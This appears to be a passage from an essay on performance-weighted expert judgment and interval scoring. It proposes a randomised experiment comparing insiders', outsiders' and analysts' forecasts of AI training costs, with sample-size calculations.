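M is the number of seed questions, s is the share of true values that fall in a band, p is the share expected there, and the sum covers all four bands. The statistic is zero when every share matches its expected value and grows as the shares move away from those values. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a statistic at least this large by chance. The analyst finds this probability from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

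The second score, informativeness, measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are compared with a flat one over the range of everyone's answers. The analyst multiplies the two scores, gives zero weight to anyone whose calibration is below a cutoff, and shares out the weight among the rest in proportion to their products. Suppose the three experts answered ten seed questions and the cutoff is 0.05:

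| Expert | True values in each band | Calibration | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0% |
| B | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.5 | 0.59 | 47% |
| C | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 53% |

Expert A gave the most concentrated answers, but six of the ten true values fell outside A's 90% intervals. Averaging the experts' probabilities with these weights raises the median estimate of the training run's cost from $500 million to about $810 million. The 90% interval runs from about $300 million to $2.1 billion.

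Cooke and colleagues tested the method on 49 studies, in which 530 experts had answered 580 seed questions in their own fields. About three quarters of the experts failed a calibration test at the 5% level. To test the weights on new questions, the researchers calculated them from 80% of each study's seed questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Forecasts combined with these weights had a higher product of calibration and informativeness than equally weighted ones in 42 of the 49 studies.

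The gain from performance weights came from narrower distributions. Calibration was slightly worse, with an average score of 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Someone mainly worried about overconfidence could reasonably choose equal weights based on these results.

Weighting also improved point forecasts. Errors from averaging the experts' medians were typically 1.65 times as large as errors from the median of the performance-weighted distribution. The weighted median's errors were therefore about 39% smaller, although Cooke and colleagues call this a 65% reduction.

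They also tested whether the differences between experts were just luck by randomly swapping answers among the members of each panel. If luck explained everything, the real panel's average calibration should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the studies, but it did so in 20. This is strong evidence that some experts are better than others at judging their own uncertainty.

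### Objections to performance weights

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether performance weighting keeps its advantage on questions not used to set the weights. He removed one seed question at a time and predicted it with weights from the others. Performance weighting won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, replied that removing a question favours the experts who did badly on it. He split the seed questions of 13 studies in half and used each half to predict the other, and performance weighting won 20 of 26 comparisons. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that another team found a significant advantage in an analysis of 28 studies, but not after expanding it to 40. The later result of 42 out of 49 is more convincing, although Cooke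 helped to produce it and it uses the score his method is designed to raise.

The scores are unreliable when there are few seed questions. Experts B and C have the same counts as two experts in an example by Hanea and Nane. Those two gave identical intervals for all ten questions and differed only in four medians, which the lower-scoring expert got exactly right. Because a true value equal to the median counts in the lower band, this reduced the calibration score from 0.83 to 0.39. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seed questions for a one-day workshop and advise against reading much into differences between fairly high scores.

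The seed questions also have to resemble the real ones, which is the main difficulty for AI because so few training costs are public. Organisers could ask about next quarter's rental price for a chip, or how many chip-hours it took to train a model whose technical report is about to appear. But an engineer who is well calibrated on rental prices may not be well calibrated on how much a company will spend in 2028. If the experts receive a briefing, it must leave out the answers to the seed questions, or the scores will only measure how carefully each expert read it.

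### Scoring a 90% interval

The interval score judges a single forecast once the true value is known. For a 90% interval:

score = width + 20 × (distance by which the true value misses the interval)

Lower scores are better, and the distance is zero if the interval contains the true value. Suppose a training run turns out to cost $700 million.

| Interval | Width | Miss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
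| $200–900 million | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| $300–600 million | 300 | 100 | 300 + 20 × 100 = 2,300 |

The wider interval is the better forecast here. If the run had cost $500 million, the narrower one would have scored better, with 300 against the wider one's 700.

The factor of 20 makes honest reporting an expert's best strategy. Raising the top of an interval by $1 million always adds one point to the score, but avoids 20 points if the cost turns out to be higher still. This improves the expected score as long as the chance of a higher cost is more than one in twenty, so an expert does best by stopping at the 95th percentile. The same reasoning puts the bottom at the 5th. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score proper if forecasters get their best expected result by reporting what they believe.

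Researchers can also use the score to compare ways of combining experts' answers. If the training run whose cost experts A, B and C estimated turns out to cost $700 million, averaging their percentiles gives a score of about 740, and averaging their probabilities gives about 1,730. If it costs $1.5 billion, averaging percentiles gives about 11,000, while averaging probabilities still gives 1,730.

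Cooke (2022), in *Rewarding Honesty vs Rewarding Accuracy*, objects that narrow intervals can make up for overconfidence under this score. Suppose a cost is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $1 billion. The honest interval, $50 million to $950 million, scores 950 on average. An interval of $100 million to $900 million misses twice as often as it should and averages 1,000, the same as an interval that covers the whole range and so never misses. Researchers should therefore report both the average score and how many intervals contained the true value.

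The calculation should also use logarithms for training costs, because if it used dollars, one bad forecast for a $5 billion run could outweigh dozens of forecasts for $5 million runs. With logarithms, the intervals in the table score 1.5 and 3.8, so the wider one still scores better.

### A randomised test for AI training costs

Researchers could use these tools to run the experiment that is missing for AI. They would recruit insiders and outsiders, then randomly assign the people in each category to four groups.

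| Group | What people read before answering |
|---|---|
| No briefing | Only the definition of each cost |
| Briefing without cost figures | The definitions and a page on chips, finance, electricity and competition |
| Briefing with a low figure | The same page, plus an estimate that GPT-4.5 cost $130 million to train |
| Briefing with a high figure | The same page, plus an estimate that GPT-4.5 cost $1.2 billion to train |

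Everyone needs the definitions, or the unbriefed group might estimate the cost of something else. Both figures come from Epoch AI's published range for GPT-4.5, so the organisers could truthfully describe each as one end of a published range and show everyone the whole range afterwards.

The participants would forecast about ten costs that should become public within a year. Candidates include the training costs of new models from DeepSeek and the Olmo team, which have published such figures before, and the yearly research compute spending of listed companies such as MiniMax. Nobody would forecast their own employer's costs, because they might already know the answer, and for a listed company it could be confidential market information.

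On the same day, one analyst would publish top-down forecasts of the same costs and another would publish bottom-up ones, all with 90% intervals. They would publish then because a trend fitted later could benefit from hindsight, as the models in the energy comparison may have. The researchers would combine each group's answers by averaging the probabilities with equal weights. Costs disclosed in the first six months could then serve as seed questions, to test whether performance weights improve forecasts of the remaining costs.

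The results could support quite different conclusions:

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Unbriefed insiders score better than outsiders and both analysts | Asking insiders |
| The trend or the itemised estimate scores as well as the insiders | Using the cheaper method |
| The briefing without figures widens intervals and improves scores | Briefing experts on outside influences |
| It widens intervals but worsens scores | Leaving experts alone, because the extra width was useless |
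| It narrows intervals and more of them miss | The worry that detail creates false confidence |
| The high and low figures pull medians apart and worsen scores | Withholding published figures |
| Either figure improves scores | Showing that figure, at least for similar costs |

The anchoring index would measure how far apart the two figures moved the medians. The comparison between insiders and outsiders is weaker than the others because researchers can't randomly assign people to jobs. If insiders did better, it might be only because they were more numerate or tried harder.

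### How many people, and which costs

Hanea and colleagues report that five to twelve experts are enough for a fairly stable average, but comparing groups takes many more. If 60% of the unbriefed group's intervals contain the true cost and a briefing raises this to 75%, researchers need about 150 independent forecasts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. If one person's errors on different costs have a correlation of 0.3, ten forecasts from that person provide only as much information as 2.7 independent ones. Each group then needs about 56 people, which comes to 224 insiders and 224 outsiders. The frontier laboratories might not allow that many staff to take part, even though no question covers their own costs.

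Anchoring would be easier to detect. The high figure is about nine times the low one, so an anchoring index of 0.3 on a logarithmic scale would make one group's typical median nearly twice the other's. If the experts' medians vary by a typical factor of 2.2, about 23 people in each of those two groups would be enough to detect this difference. Some of them could be former employees and chip suppliers. Many participants would already know the published figures, which would weaken the effect. Colleagues might also compare their briefings unless they all answered on the same day.

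Adding participants would do little to settle whether people are more accurate than a trend line, because that comparison depends on the number of costs. With ten costs, one method would have to be more accurate on at least nine for the result to be significant at the 5% level. Even this threshold assumes that the costs are independent, but a jump in chip prices would affect them all.

The costs that become public will also be unrepresentative. Developers may publish a figure because it is flatteringly low, and the highest-spending developers publish the least about their costs. Researchers could partly guard against this by committing to a list of costs in advance and naming an independent panel to estimate any that remain secret. But a method that works for DeepSeek's published costs might still fail for a frontier training run at OpenAI.

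Late disclosure of the true costs would delay only the results on accuracy. The researchers could still report within weeks whether the briefing had widened the experts' intervals and how far each figure in it had moved their medians, since neither result depends on the true costs.
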